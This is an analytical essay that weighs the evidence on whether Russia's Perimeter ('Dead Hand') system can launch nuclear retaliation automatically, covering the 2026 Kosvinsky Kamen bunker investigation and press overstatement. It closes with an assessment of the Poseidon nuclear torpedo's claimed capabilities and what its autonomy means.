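Surikov contradicted both men. According to Hines and colleagues, he said that he and his subordinates designed the whole arrangement, including seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that the director of his institute and the party secretary for military industry approved it. He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it, and the trigger "was never realized". The interviewers inferred that this happened after September 1984, when Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff. Surikov also said that Korobushin, the general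 who had told BDM that the trigger existed, was the adviser who persuaded Akhromeev to reject it.

Surikov is fairly believable because a designer has little to gain from saying that his own project came to nothing. But he could speak with authority only about his own design, and another institute could have built a different trigger without telling him.

Danilevich supports Surikov, though less firmly than a summary of his interview suggests. He first described a missile that the Soviet side would launch after seismic readings showed a massive strike, and said the Americans had the same thing. Hines pointed out that someone had to push a button to launch the American rocket. Danilevich agreed, and said "the missile was launched and the signal was transmitted automatically". Asked directly about automatic retaliation, he said both sides had had such ideas, but the Soviet side had rejected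 it because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. The tape is unclear at one important point, where the transcriber guessed the words "not being realized".

Hines considered Danilevich perhaps the most credible authority on Soviet strategy. Another general, Iurii Kirshin, told Hines that Danilevich was better informed than Korobushin about doctrine, but that Korobushin was technically very knowledgeable. Danilevich is therefore the better witness on whether the General Staff wanted an automatic trigger, but his expertise in strategy is less helpful in establishing whether one existed, because that is a technical question.

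Two separate designs would explain part of the conflict between these accounts. In Kataev's description, which Surikov's resembles, sensors fire the command missile directly. In Blair's and Podvig's, the sensors inform a command post, which sends an order to the missiles. Akhromeev could have rejected the first design and kept the second, which included officers. Surikov, Danilevich and Yarynich would then all be correct, and Blair nearly so. Korobushin and Kataev would still be wrong, unless they were describing an approved design as if it had entered service.

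Hines thought the Soviet Union had very probably deployed the command missiles. He thought Surikov's institute had probably taken the trigger beyond basic research to a design, and possibly to prototype tests. Both judgments still seem fair. Even on Korobushin's account, nobody is known to have switched the trigger on. Kataev said in the same interview that his department had regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and had kept someone on duty every night. If a trigger for use in a crisis had existed, that was the time to activate it, but neither Korobushin nor Kataev says that anyone did.

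### The Belyakov memorandum

The interviews took place years after the events. The only Soviet document from the time that bears directly on the question is a 1985 memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the department where Kataev worked. Podvig published part of it in 2006 on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Belyakov complained that a proposal of extreme military and political importance had not received enough attention. The proposal was to create "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that the top command would activate in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary".

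Belyakov was writing to colleagues, not to foreigners, and his job required him to know which strategic systems were under development. He would probably not have asked for the creation of a system that already worked, so the memorandum is strong evidence that no automatic trigger was in service by the early 1980s. It can't show what happened after 1985, although Surikov's story of a later rejection would be consistent with it. A weaker reading is that the equipment existed and Belyakov wanted a policy of activating it and telling the Americans, but "create" is an odd word for that.

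Podvig's conclusion has changed. In 2006 he wrote that the Soviet Union never built the automatic machine. In 2025 he wrote that the idea had lacked support among the leadership and that the command system had never operated in this mode. In September 2026 he responded to a retired general's statement that the modernised system can work in both automated and automatic modes. He wrote that this capability had already existed in the 1980s, though the Soviet side didn't use it.

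"Never built" and "built but not used" are different claims, and he doesn't explain the change. The practical difference may be small, since engineers would only have had to connect the reserve post's final signal to the transmitter.

### One name for several things

Kataev used "Dead Hand" for one of two ways of firing the command missiles, while Korobushin used it for the entire system. Podvig used it in 2006 for the automatic machine that Belyakov wanted, but by 2026 he was using it for the general Soviet approach to surviving a decapitation strike. One person can therefore say that the Dead Hand exists and another that nobody ever built it, even if they agree about which equipment existed.

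The other common mistake is to confuse automatic transmission of a launch order with an automatic decision to launch. In a 2003 article, Blair wrote that radio nodes near Moscow could launch the communications rockets by remote control, and that these could then launch nearly the whole Russian missile force "without human intervention". *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) cites that article for the view that the automatic trigger became operational. But somebody has to operate a remote control, and Blair doesn't say in that passage that a machine would do it.

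On the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, a reader quoted the same passage to Podvig as evidence that Perimeter responds automatically. Podvig replied that Blair had confused separate matters. Missiles could launch without any action by division or regiment crews, he said, but this had little or nothing to do with an automatic response. Danilevich's interview shows that the same confusion can arise between two experts.

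These two mistakes explain most of the apparent disagreement between Blair and Podvig, and much of how newspapers have interpreted it, but not the conflict between Surikov and Korobushin. Both men described sensors that would launch the command missiles without anyone pressing a button, but they disagreed about whether such a system existed.

### Would the officers have made a difference?

Podvig doubts that it matters much whether the reserve post has a human operator or is automatic. If the rule is to launch when certain conditions hold, he asks, does it matter whether an operator deep in a mountain sees a red light and turns a key, or the signal goes straight to the circuit? An officer trained to follow the procedure exactly would make little difference.

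An incident from Yarynich's book suggests that officers don't always follow procedure. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatically generated order to about thirty command centres of the Rocket Forces. Only one, at missile-division level, obeyed and put its unit on alert. The others recognised the order as a mistake.

Accounts of this incident usually call the order a preliminary command, as Podvig does in his 2026 article. But Podvig explains in his 2025 paper that Yarynich used the term in a different sense. The order was for units to raise their alert level, as they would in a crisis. It did not enable a launch, so the incident was less dangerous than the name implies.

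It is still evidence that officers will question an order that makes no sense. But those officers were on duty in peacetime, when nothing else suggested a war. The officers in the reserve post would have lost contact with their superiors, and their instruments would be showing nuclear explosions, so they would have far less reason to suspect an error. One centre did obey, which is also worrying because a single reserve post is enough to start a launch. If the leaders had authorised three posts, and each had an independent one-in-thirty chance of acting on a false signal, the chance that at least one would act would be almost one in ten.

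Removing the officers would also have made the preliminary command riskier to send. In the Soviet procedure, leaders could send it on a doubtful warning because it launched nothing and other people would still have to decide whether to launch. In automatic mode, the same command would arm a machine and be the last human decision. Leaders would then need to treat a step that designers had made easy to take as carefully as a launch order.

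Podvig reports that Perimeter's designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. A trigger that relied on seismic and light sensors would have had great difficulty meeting that standard during a conventional war. Podvig also finds no sign that leaders sent the preliminary command during either of the best-known false alarms, in September 1983 and January 1995. If they had, an automatic mode would have needed only a positive sensor reading and a dead telephone line to launch.

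### Was Perimeter meant to restrain Soviet leaders?

Yarynich and other former officers argued that Perimeter was meant to ease the pressure on Soviet leaders to fire on a doubtful warning. Without a backup, a leader can fire at once and perhaps start a war by mistake, or wait and perhaps die with his missiles still in their silos. With Perimeter, he can send the preliminary command and wait. The survivors will retaliate if the warning is true, and nothing happens if it is false.

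The logic is sound, and a simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Let:

- p = the chance that the warning is real
- r = the chance of retaliation if the leader waits
- V = the value the leader places on retaliating after a real attack
- L = the loss from launching on a false alarm

Assume that missiles launched at once are certain to get away. If the attack is real, firing immediately rather than waiting then gains the leader (1 − r) × V. If it is not, firing costs L. The leader should fire only if:

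p × (1 − r) × V > (1 − p) × L

Suppose that V and L are equal. If r is 0.2, the leader fires once he is more than 56 per cent sure that the attack is real. If Perimeter raises r to 0.9, he has to be 91 per cent sure.

In the model, a leader who distrusts his officers also has a reason to take them out of the process, a point that is easy to miss in Yarynich's argument. Suppose that the missiles and radio links have a 0.9 chance of surviving, but the leader thinks his officers are only 50 per cent likely to go through with the launch. Then r is 0.45 and he will fire at 65 per cent. With an automatic mode, he would wait until 91 per cent. Yarynich believed that Perimeter restrained leaders and that officers had the last word, but the first belief is not evidence for the second.

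Perimeter fits Soviet strategy well, which gives the argument some support. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union considered launching on warning but chose to ride out an attack instead. Its radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough, and satellites would not have added much time. Podvig wrote on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) that the Soviet Union did not have two types of sensor, as the United States did, and had to build its command system accordingly.

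The leaders fit the argument less well, because they do not seem to have been hasty. Danilevich remembered a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had to press a button to authorise a simulated retaliatory strike. Brezhnev was pale and trembling, and repeatedly asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. Burr and Savranskaya cite testimony that the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, forbade officials even to discuss launching on warning. General Igor Illarionov, an aide to a later defence minister, told BDM that neither Nikita Khrushchev nor Brezhnev wanted personal responsibility for the decision. Such leaders may instead have liked Perimeter because it would let them send a preliminary command and leave the final choice to somebody else.

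The armed forces were also preparing to launch quickly. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that the main objective had been a control system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack. He said a decision from Moscow took thirteen seconds to reach every launch site, so there was time to fire even if the leaders deliberated for more than ten minutes. Podvig also describes a move in the early 1980s towards launching during an attack, though he says the decision would still have waited for the first explosions.

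Perimeter could help leaders launch sooner as well as allow them to wait. Kataev said one use of the command missiles was for when leaders had decided to launch but had too little time before impact for the normal procedure.

The system may not have reassured anyone. Surikov said that the leaders who really understood Soviet forces did not trust them to survive an attack and respond effectively, so they preferred to strike first. In 1993, Kalashnikov still thought that improvements to the command system had not made enough difference. Danilevich was more confident, saying that a reserve of one tenth of the original nuclear force would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. If he was right, the Soviet Union could have caused that damage even under the Rocket Forces institute's pessimistic estimate.

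Perimeter probably did encourage restraint, and some of its designers may have intended this. But the claim that restraint was its main purpose rests on what former officers said after the Cold War, when it was also the most flattering explanation they could give. Writing in 1985, Belyakov instead saw the automatic version as a way to frighten the Americans by telling them about it.

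## What is known of Perimeter in Russia today

Russian officers have said several times since 1991 that Perimeter exists, works and has improved. They have said very little about whether a person or a machine would give the launch order. Most of the new evidence comes from an investigation of one command bunker in the Urals, which journalists published in September 2026, and from a retired general's articles in a veterans' newspaper.

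### What Russian officers have said

*Insurance against apocalypse* (SB News, 2026) reports that Sergei Karakaev, then commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed to Russian media in 2011 that Perimeter existed and said it was always on duty. This doesn't settle who would give the order, because officers can keep a system ready around the clock and still have to make the last decision themselves.

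Viktor Yesin, chief of the Rocket Forces' main staff from 1994 to 1996, gave the best-known confirmation in a November 2018 interview with the weekly *Zvezda*. "The 'Perimeter' system is functioning, and it is even improved," he said, according to an Interfax report translated in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, a post on a blog about Russian defence policy. Asked whether Perimeter could guarantee retaliation after a first strike, Yesin said that by the time it was working, Russia would have few means left and could launch only the missiles that had survived. He was arguing that Russia should switch to pre-emptive strikes if the United States put missiles in Europe, so he had a reason to play down retaliation. He had also left his post 22 years earlier and may have known of the improvements only at second hand. The blog post points out that he didn't describe how anyone would switch the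 system on, or mention the sensors that supposedly let it act alone.

Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, wrote in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter evaluated the situation and made decisions independently, though many conditions could block it. He added that Russia took it off combat duty in June 1995, at American insistence, as part of the START I arms treaty. Another post on the same blog summarises the article and puts a question mark after the treaty's name. It adds that Timoshenko probably had some first-hand experience, though the article mentions none. If Russia did withdraw the system in 1995, Karakaev's statement means it was back by 2011.

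The equipment has changed. The first command missile was a converted silo missile, and two mobile ones, Gorn and Sirena, followed. Mikhail Khodorkovsky writes in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (2026) that a successor based on the modern Yars missile was due by 2025. Khodorkovsky is an exiled Russian businessman who founded the Dossier Center, one of the three organisations behind the 2026 investigation. New missiles make a launch order more likely to get through, but they do not affect who would give it.

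### The bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen

The Danish outlet Danwatch, The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center investigated Object 1335, the bunker inside the mountain Kosvinsky Kamen that serves as a reserve command post. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) reports that the team collected more than two million documents from a public database of Russian military procurement over many months in 2024. The team used scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus, while the Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access.

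From 2018 the Defence Ministry placed thousands of orders for the site. By 2024 it had bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable, enough cement for a building of 30 to 40 storeys and enough steel for three Eiffel towers. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) puts the steel at about 20,000 tonnes. The documents mention at least 24 underground chambers. The main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart in a straight line. Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021. In 2020, contractors used 361.4 kilometres of cable, 5,429 light fittings, 30 transformers and 160 ventilation units. Satellite images show a new road and large heaps of excavated rock.

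These figures leave little doubt that Russia carried out a major expansion. They also suggest that people would be inside, though they don't show how the command equipment works. The orders included mine ventilation, earthquake-resistant air conditioning, and filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination. The air conditioning could be for electronics, but the filters and the thousands of lamps are for a crew, although that crew might only maintain the machinery.

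Danwatch also interviewed former soldiers from the base and a Russian major general, and relied partly on articles by officers to work out the site's purpose. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, wrote in 2022 that work was under way at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty. In 2025 a Colonel Andreyev wrote that the site had gone on full combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation.

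Danwatch concluded that Russia had "reactivated" a doomsday system that analysts had believed dormant for decades. Podvig, quoted by the Dossier Center, replied that the system could not be reactivated because it had never been deactivated. The best evidence for this is a poster, found by the Dossier Center, on the history of military unit 20003, which operates the bunker. The first proposals for a command post with "absolute" protection date from 1975 to 1980, when engineers also showed that deeply buried antennas were feasible. In 1981 designers planned the site, code-named Grot, as a backup central command post for the Rocket Forces. Measurements confirmed that radio waves passed through the rock unusually well. Construction began in 1982 and, according to the poster, "continues to the present day".

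The poster makes Danwatch's word hard to defend for the bunker. It is weaker evidence about the command missiles, which Russia could have taken off duty while unit 20003 kept working underground. Andreyev's date of 2023 need not contradict Podvig, because new control equipment can enter service at a post that never stopped running. Podvig accepts that the upgrade was significant and probably expanded the site's capabilities, but he sees no sign that the site's function has changed.

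Explanations for the building work also differ. Andy Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defense, said Putin was paranoid about strikes meant to kill the leadership, according to InternetUA's *Deep under the Urals they are hiding the “Dead Hand”* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the Sunday Times article. Jeffrey Lewis of Stanford University thought Russia was worried about American capabilities, including increasingly accurate conventional weapons. Podvig rejects the talk of paranoia and thinks a command system that can survive an attack is a normal and even essential part of a nuclear force. The Soviet Union started the bunker long before Putin came to power, which supports Podvig on this point, but Lewis's explanation could still account for the expansion after 2018.

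### General Khalin's two modes

Khalin's claim matters most for the question of automation. He helped to develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. According to Khodorkovsky, Khalin wrote that Russia's leadership now had virtually reliable technical means of retaliating in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Podvig gives the original Russian phrase as *kak v avtomatizirovannom, tak i v avtomaticheskom rezhime*. The Insider reports that in 2026 Khalin again wrote that the site had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

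This can't be the usual translation error, because Khalin uses both Russian words and contrasts them. The first word alone would be enough to describe a system in which an officer always takes the last step. The natural reading is that the equipment has a setting in which no officer has to act once the conditions are met.

Khalin claims only that the setting exists, not that anyone has switched it on, and Khodorkovsky explains that the leadership would have to select it first. It is also unclear from the phrase which steps the automatic mode covers. Surviving silo missiles already launch without their crews once they receive a radioed order, and an engineer could call that an automatic strike too. But that would be an odd way to describe a new control component at a command post, which issues the order.

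Khalin worked on the equipment, so he is a strong witness to what it can do. He is a weaker witness on whether the General Staff would ever permit the automatic mode, because engineers do not make that decision. He also had an interest in praising his own work, and "virtually reliable" is a bold description of a system that nobody can test under a real nuclear attack.

He was writing in *Veteran-Raketchik* ("Veteran Missileman"), a quarterly for former members of the Rocket Forces. The first issue of 2026, on rvsn.info, consists largely of military history and Defence Ministry press items about lieutenants' first duty shifts, a new museum and a meeting of a youth organisation. A deliberate bluff is less likely because a government that wanted to frighten Washington would be unlikely to choose such a paper. But anyone can read it online, and an officer who wrote freely about one of Russia's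 most secret sites presumably didn't expect to get into trouble.

### Does it matter who turns the last key?

Podvig is not very alarmed by Khalin's statement because he thinks the automatic option already existed in the 1980s. He says the procedure makes automatic operation possible "in principle", since after the preliminary command the system needs only confirmation of an attack. But a new component that has been through years of trial duty is more than a possibility in principle. Even if the extra wiring is trivial, leaders are more likely to use a mode that engineers have installed and tested than one they would have to improvise.

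He also doubts that it matters whether an officer or a circuit takes the final step in a launch. Khodorkovsky thinks it matters enormously, because a person can hesitate, question the information and check it again.

A circuit can do some of that too. Designers can make it wait an hour, compare several detectors or require more than one explosion. But it uses only the inputs they connected to it, so an officer has an advantage in situations they didn't foresee. He might know that technicians had replaced a detector the day before, that conventional bombs were falling near the sensors, or that the line to Moscow often failed in that way. He might hear from another bunker, or pick up an ordinary radio broadcast from a city that the instruments showed as destroyed.

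An officer at Kosvinsky Kamen might also have more time than a leader who receives a warning of incoming missiles. The bunker should survive a direct hit, so he doesn't have to act before the warheads land. But if he waits, further strikes could destroy the missiles he is supposed to launch. He could also refuse to launch, on the ground that killing millions of people would no longer protect anyone, though a military planner would call his ability to refuse a defect.

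None of it helps if the officer simply obeys his instruments, which is Podvig's point. He thinks the automation to worry about comes earlier, when people assess the warning data and decide whether to send the preliminary command. A simple model shows when he is right. Suppose that a false warning has led the leaders to send it. Let:

- x = the chance that the leaders then order a launch themselves
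- y = the chance that, if they don't, contact fails and the detectors falsely record nuclear explosions
- v = the chance that the officers in the bunker refuse to act on those readings

The chance of a mistaken launch is then:

x + (1 − x) × y × (1 − v)

In automatic mode, v is 0. Suppose x is 0.05, y is 0.001, and v is 0.5 when officers are in charge. Removing the officers then raises the chance of a mistaken launch from about 5.05 to 5.10 per cent. Almost all the danger in this example comes from the leaders' reaction to the false warning, so better warning would reduce it far more than better officers would.

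But Podvig also holds that Russia plans to absorb an attack before it retaliates. In that case x is close to 0, and removing the officers doubles the risk, but only from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000. In a conventional war, y could be far higher. If it were 0.05, removing the officers would raise the risk from 2.5 to 5 per cent.

The risk of an accident also depends on when leaders send the preliminary command. Podvig writes that they would normally send it only after detecting a missile attack. Under the automatic scheme that a Soviet official proposed in 1985, they would presumably have sent it when a crisis began. An accident could then happen without a false warning, and only the officers could stop it. So Podvig's argument holds if leaders wait for a warning, but not if they switch to automatic mode as soon as a crisis starts. Khalin's statement, as Podvig and Khodorkovsky report it,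 does not indicate when they would switch.

Podvig writes that if the people who assess a warning act automatically, their presence may not matter. He acknowledges that some operators have acted reasonably, such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer during the false alarm of September 1983, though he considers that story more complicated than people usually think. Putin cited the same incident on 1 October 2026, five days after the investigation appeared. According to SB News, he said it could have ended very differently with artificial intelligence in Petrov's place. His remark supports keeping people in the warning system but does not address what happens in the bunker.

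### How "can" became "will"

Many outlets took up Danwatch's idea of a revival. In Ukraine, Kaduk (2026) wrote in *Putin's “Dead Hand”* that Russia had revived its system for a retaliatory nuclear strike. The Lithuanian outlet Lrytas ran the headline *Russia is resurrecting the “Dead Hand”* (2026). *Objekt 1335* (2026), in the Austrian tabloid Heute, has "Putin's 'dead hand' for atomic annihilation" in its headline, but its summary describes a system for transmitting launch orders. NV's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to ‘Dead Hand’ nuclear command system* (2026) was more careful, and its headline fits the evidence well. Podvig found the Dossier Center's article the most detailed of the three originals and the only one to avoid talk of reactivation.

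Calling Perimeter "revived" gets its history wrong. The mistake about its automation came from leaving out conditions, which can happen within a single article. Khodorkovsky writes in the body of his article that leaders would first have to put the system into automatic mode. The line under his headline omits this condition and cites one of the system's developers as saying that it "can now retaliate without human involvement".

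*Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the Russian government's official daily, covered the investigation the day after it appeared and went further. Esina (2026), in *Russia has modernised the “Perimeter” nuclear retaliation system*, writes that an autonomous control system based on artificial intelligence decides whether to launch the command missiles. According to the article, the system can start to act without an order from the Defence Ministry if seismic and radiation readings indicate a nuclear attack on Russia. Leaders can also start a timer, and the system then acts unless somebody switches it off in time.

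The timer that Esina presents as a working feature closely resembles a design that the Soviet Union abandoned. According to The Insider, planners considered letting the command missiles launch automatically if no order to stop arrived within a set period, but dropped the idea because they feared they would be unable to halt the process. Esina also misnames Valery Yarynich, the colonel who insisted that officers had the final decision, as "Vladimir Yarynin", and quotes him only as saying that he knew no reliable way to disable Perimeter.

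*Expert Khodarenok explained the purpose of the Russian "Perimeter" system* (Tyulyubaeva, 2026), on the website of Russian state television, quotes Colonel Mikhail Khodarenok as saying that Perimeter "will set in motion" the country's nuclear forces if contact with the leadership is lost after nuclear strikes on Russia. He may have been speaking loosely, as people do when they say an alarm system calls the police. But readers who don't know about the officers will imagine a machine acting alone.

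| Version | What takes the last step | What leaders must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Khalin, as Podvig quotes him | An officer or a machine, depending on the mode | Not stated |
| Khodorkovsky, main text | A machine, in automatic mode | Select that mode |
| Khodorkovsky, line under the headline | A machine | Not stated |
| Esina | Artificial intelligence, or a timer | Nothing, or start the timer |
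| Tyulyubaeva, quoting Khodarenok | "Perimeter" | Not stated |

These versions were not each copied from the one before. Esina doesn't mention Khalin, and most of her description of the machinery seems to be older popular lore added to the news about the bunker. Press accounts have long mixed lore with news. History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, an extract from a 2009 magazine article about Yarynich, says the system was meant to guarantee "an automatic Soviet response". ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, which summarised the same article, at least added that the machine "wasn't totally automatic".

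Some Russian outlets presented the supposed absence of people as an advantage. Sokolov (2026) did so in the headline, *Two kilometres underground, an order that does not need the living*. *“The Living Can Be Bribed”* (2026), from the tabloid site Life.ru, relayed the views of Stanislav Krapivnik, a former American army officer, under a second headline saying that nobody could frighten or deceive Perimeter. Nobody can bribe or frighten a circuit, but someone could deceive one by faking a signal from the General Staff. The system might then register the leaders as still alive, in which case it would not launch.

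The political philosopher Alexander Kazakov, a pro-government commentator, agreed with Podvig on the question of revival. *Expert Kazakov: the “Perimeter” defence system in Russia was never switched off* (Belkin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the system had always worked around the clock and that its modernisation was "other news".

The Belarusian article in SB News, from 4 December, calls the Sunday Times report propaganda. It says the British newspaper claimed that artificial intelligence controls Perimeter, and compares this to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. InternetUA's long retelling of the Sunday Times article contains no such claim, but *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* had itself made that claim more than two months earlier. SB News itself describes a system that, once in combat mode, looks for signs of a nuclear attack, queries the leadership and retaliates if it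 gets no reply. A simple fixed rule could do this without artificial intelligence.

The strongest claims of automation in 2026 therefore came from journalists and commentators, some of them employed by the Russian state, and not from the officials who control the weapons. Nothing suggests that anyone in the government decided to spread a claim they knew to be false, so "bluff" is the wrong word on present evidence. If the government noticed the claim in its own newspaper and chose not to correct it, that is closer to deliberate ambiguity.

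## Poseidon: the publicity and the weapon

Poseidon is a very large Russian torpedo, powered by a nuclear reactor and armed with a nuclear warhead. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, whereas Russian officials and state media have talked about Poseidon for more than a decade, and it still isn't in service. Poseidon's autonomy concerns how it would travel after someone launched it. Journalists often call it an autonomous doomsday weapon, which makes it sound like a machine that could decide to fight a nuclear war, but nothing published supports that.

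### From a television slide to a sea trial

The idea is older than the ballistic-missile submarine. According to PISM's *Russia’s Status-6 Nuclear Submarine Drone (Poseidon)* (2018), a paper from a Polish research institute, Stalin approved work on the T-15, a 40-tonne battery-powered torpedo with a range of 30 kilometres, meant to destroy naval bases such as Pearl Harbor or Gibraltar. The Soviet navy rejected it in 1954. In 1961 the physicist Andrei Sakharov proposed a nuclear-powered torpedo with a 100-megaton warhead and a far longer range. The navy rejected that too, because by then it had ballistic-missile submarines.

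In November 2015 Russian state television filmed President Putin meeting defence officials, and the footage showed a page describing a project called Status-6. The page gave a range of 10,000 kilometres. The weapon's main purpose was to destroy important targets on an enemy's coast and contaminate large areas permanently. The Kremlin called the disclosure an accident, but government-controlled media then discussed the project at length and illustrated it with simulated pictures of a 100-megaton explosion, which makes the leak look staged. A staged leak can still describe a real project, and PISM notes that news of this one had leaked from the Pentagon, under the NATO codename Kanyon, before the page appeared.

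In February 2018 the Pentagon confirmed in its Nuclear Posture Review that Russia was developing the torpedo. Putin officially presented it a month later, along with five other new weapons. That summer Russia renamed it Poseidon and released a video of a prototype, or perhaps a mock-up.

The announcements that followed don't fit together well. In February 2019 Putin said that Russia had successfully completed underwater tests, as Natalucci reported in *Russia completes testing of ‘Poseidon' thermonuclear torpedo*. In January 2023 the state news agency TASS said that the submarine Belgorod had ejected mock-ups, and a few days later that a factory had made the first batch of Poseidons for it. But on 29 October 2025 Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon the day before and that its reactor had started "for the first time". The War Zone's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo,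 Putin Claims* (2025) infers that earlier trials at sea had not used the reactor. If so, Russia announced a production batch more than two and a half years before the reactor first ran at sea.

The press has overstated Poseidon's readiness even more. In May 2026 Aris published an article headed *Russia deploys Poseidon nuclear torpedoes and Satan II ICBMs* (2026). *“Poseidon” will soon go on combat duty* (2026), from the state broadcaster Vesti, reports that on 26 July Putin told a group of sailors that Poseidon was in its final stage and that Russia was moving towards finishing the work and putting it on combat duty, so it was not yet on combat duty then. The same day the head of the navy, Admiral Alexander Moiseev, said the fleet already had a submarine that could carry Poseidon, *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* reported. He presumably meant Belgorod, a converted cruise-missile submarine that entered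 service in 2022 and has room for six.

Khabarovsk is the first submarine Russia has built specifically to carry Poseidon. Nilsen (2026) writes in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* that construction began in July 2014, more than a year before the television slide, and that the navy was supposed to receive the submarine in 2020. The shipyard launched it on 1 November 2025. Posts by Russian military bloggers and a photograph on social media indicate that it first went to sea on 17 August 2026.

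Forecasts of when the submarine Khabarovsk will enter service vary. *Terror of the oceans has frightened the West* (*Argumenty i Fakty*, 2026) gives the end of 2026. The head of a Russian fleet-support movement told a maritime forum in October that it would be "soon", according to *“Khabarovsk” will soon join the navy* (Sputnik, 2026). *Izvestia*, in an article relayed by the Chinese outlet ifeng as *Tests of Russia's “Poseidon” advance* (2026), expected delivery in one to two years and the first Poseidon patrols before 2030. *Izvestia*'s timetable seems the most realistic, because the submarine began sea trials only in August and the torpedo is still being tested. The shipyard handed over a different submarine, Perm, on 10 November, according to *Sevmash handed over the submarine “Perm”* (RIA Novosti, 2026). No report of Khabarovsk's handover had appeared by early December.

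### What outsiders have seen

Outsiders have seen much more of the submarines and shore facilities than of the weapon. In the summer of 2021, satellite images showed a Poseidon test round, or something of similar size, on a support ship at Severodvinsk, the White Sea port where the shipyard is. Nilsen reports that a special port facility there supports the programme and that Russia is building another for the Pacific Fleet, which will receive Khabarovsk. Surface ships and Belgorod have taken the weapon into Arctic waters for testing.

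No outsider has publicly confirmed that a Poseidon has travelled under its own nuclear power. The War Zone found no independent verification of the October 2025 test and few of the signs that might have accompanied it, such as movements of Russian monitoring ships and NATO intelligence vessels. The analyst Thord Are Iversen found six unidentified ships that day off the eastern coast of Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago that Russia has used for many weapons tests. They were well away from any civilian route, but Iversen called the findings preliminary. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025) presents the test as a fact in its headline but refers in its text to the "announcement of a test". Putin said that the reactor ran for a certain time, but he did not say how far or how fast the vehicle went.

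The published performance figures are mostly claims and guesses.

| | Claims in Russia and the press | Outside assessments | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Range** | 10,000 km | Analysts give the same figure | Depends on the reactor, which Putin says has run once at sea |
| **Depth** | 1,000 m | Repeated, not confirmed | None |
| **Speed** | 60 to 70 knots, sometimes 100 | 100 knots may well be an exaggeration | None |
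| **Yield** | More powerful than the Sarmat missile; 100 megatons on television | About 2 megatons, or at most a few | None |
| **Effects** | A tsunami and lasting contamination | Doubtful | Cold War research points the other way |

The range is the easiest claim to accept. A reactor can run for months without refuelling, so if this one works reliably, 10,000 kilometres is not a demanding distance. The speed is harder to believe, particularly at the upper end. Surikova (2026), in an article for the news site Lenta.ru headed *“It can't be reached, can't be caught, and the strike can't be cancelled”*, cites a calculation that Poseidon could cover 10,000 kilometres in 90 hours, which is 111 kilometres an hour, or 60 knots. A speed of 100 knots would need far more power, because the power needed to move through water rises roughly with the cube of speed. Geopolitical Monitor, in a sceptical article,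 estimates that 180 kilometres an hour would take a reactor of at least 15 to 20 megawatts. By the same rule, 111 kilometres an hour would take less than a quarter of that. The power requirement is therefore a good reason to doubt the highest claimed speed, but only a weak reason to doubt that a slower weapon exists.

Putin has said that Poseidon is more powerful than Sarmat, Russia's newest heavy intercontinental missile, but this doesn't establish a yield of 100 megatons. PISM thinks a warhead of up to a few megatons would be more rational. The difference matters less than it sounds because either warhead would destroy a port, and the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of the yield. A 100-megaton warhead would have less than four times the blast radius of a 2-megaton one.

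The claim that Poseidon could cause a tsunami is the least well supported. The fleet-support official quoted by Sputnik described a 200-metre blast wave but did not make clear whether he meant its height or its reach. According to PISM, an underwater explosion does not reliably produce a tsunami. PISM also says that a "cobalt bomb", a warhead with a coating meant to cause lasting contamination, would work on a large scale only with several warheads and a huge amount of cobalt. A nuclear explosion in a harbour would still throw radioactive water over the surrounding city.

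### What "autonomous" means for a torpedo

The 2015 slide labelled the weapon an "autonomous underwater vehicle". Engineers use "autonomous" for several different abilities. According to Furgolle (2026), in *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, a study from the French institute Ifri, the word in industry often means simply how long a machine can run without outside help. Military drones are meant to do more, adapting their behaviour to what they perceive and reacting to events on a long mission. Furgolle considers fully autonomous military use embryonic, with most underwater drones still remotely controlled or supervised. The study leaves out torpedoes, and Poseidon's basic mission is in some ways easier than a military drone's, because it doesn't have to inspect anything, distinguish friend from foe or come home.

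To attack a port, Poseidon needs endurance and navigation. Submarines can navigate underwater without satellites, as the American submarine Nautilus did when it crossed under the Arctic ice in 1958, before navigation satellites existed. Geopolitical Monitor therefore goes too far in arguing that this is impossible because satellite signals don't penetrate the sea. Submarines measure their own movements with gyroscopes and accelerometers, and the error accumulates slowly. As an illustration, a drift of one nautical mile a day would put Poseidon about 7 kilometres off course after 90 hours. A warhead of a few megatons could make up for much of that error, and the vehicle might reduce it by comparing the sea floor with a stored map.

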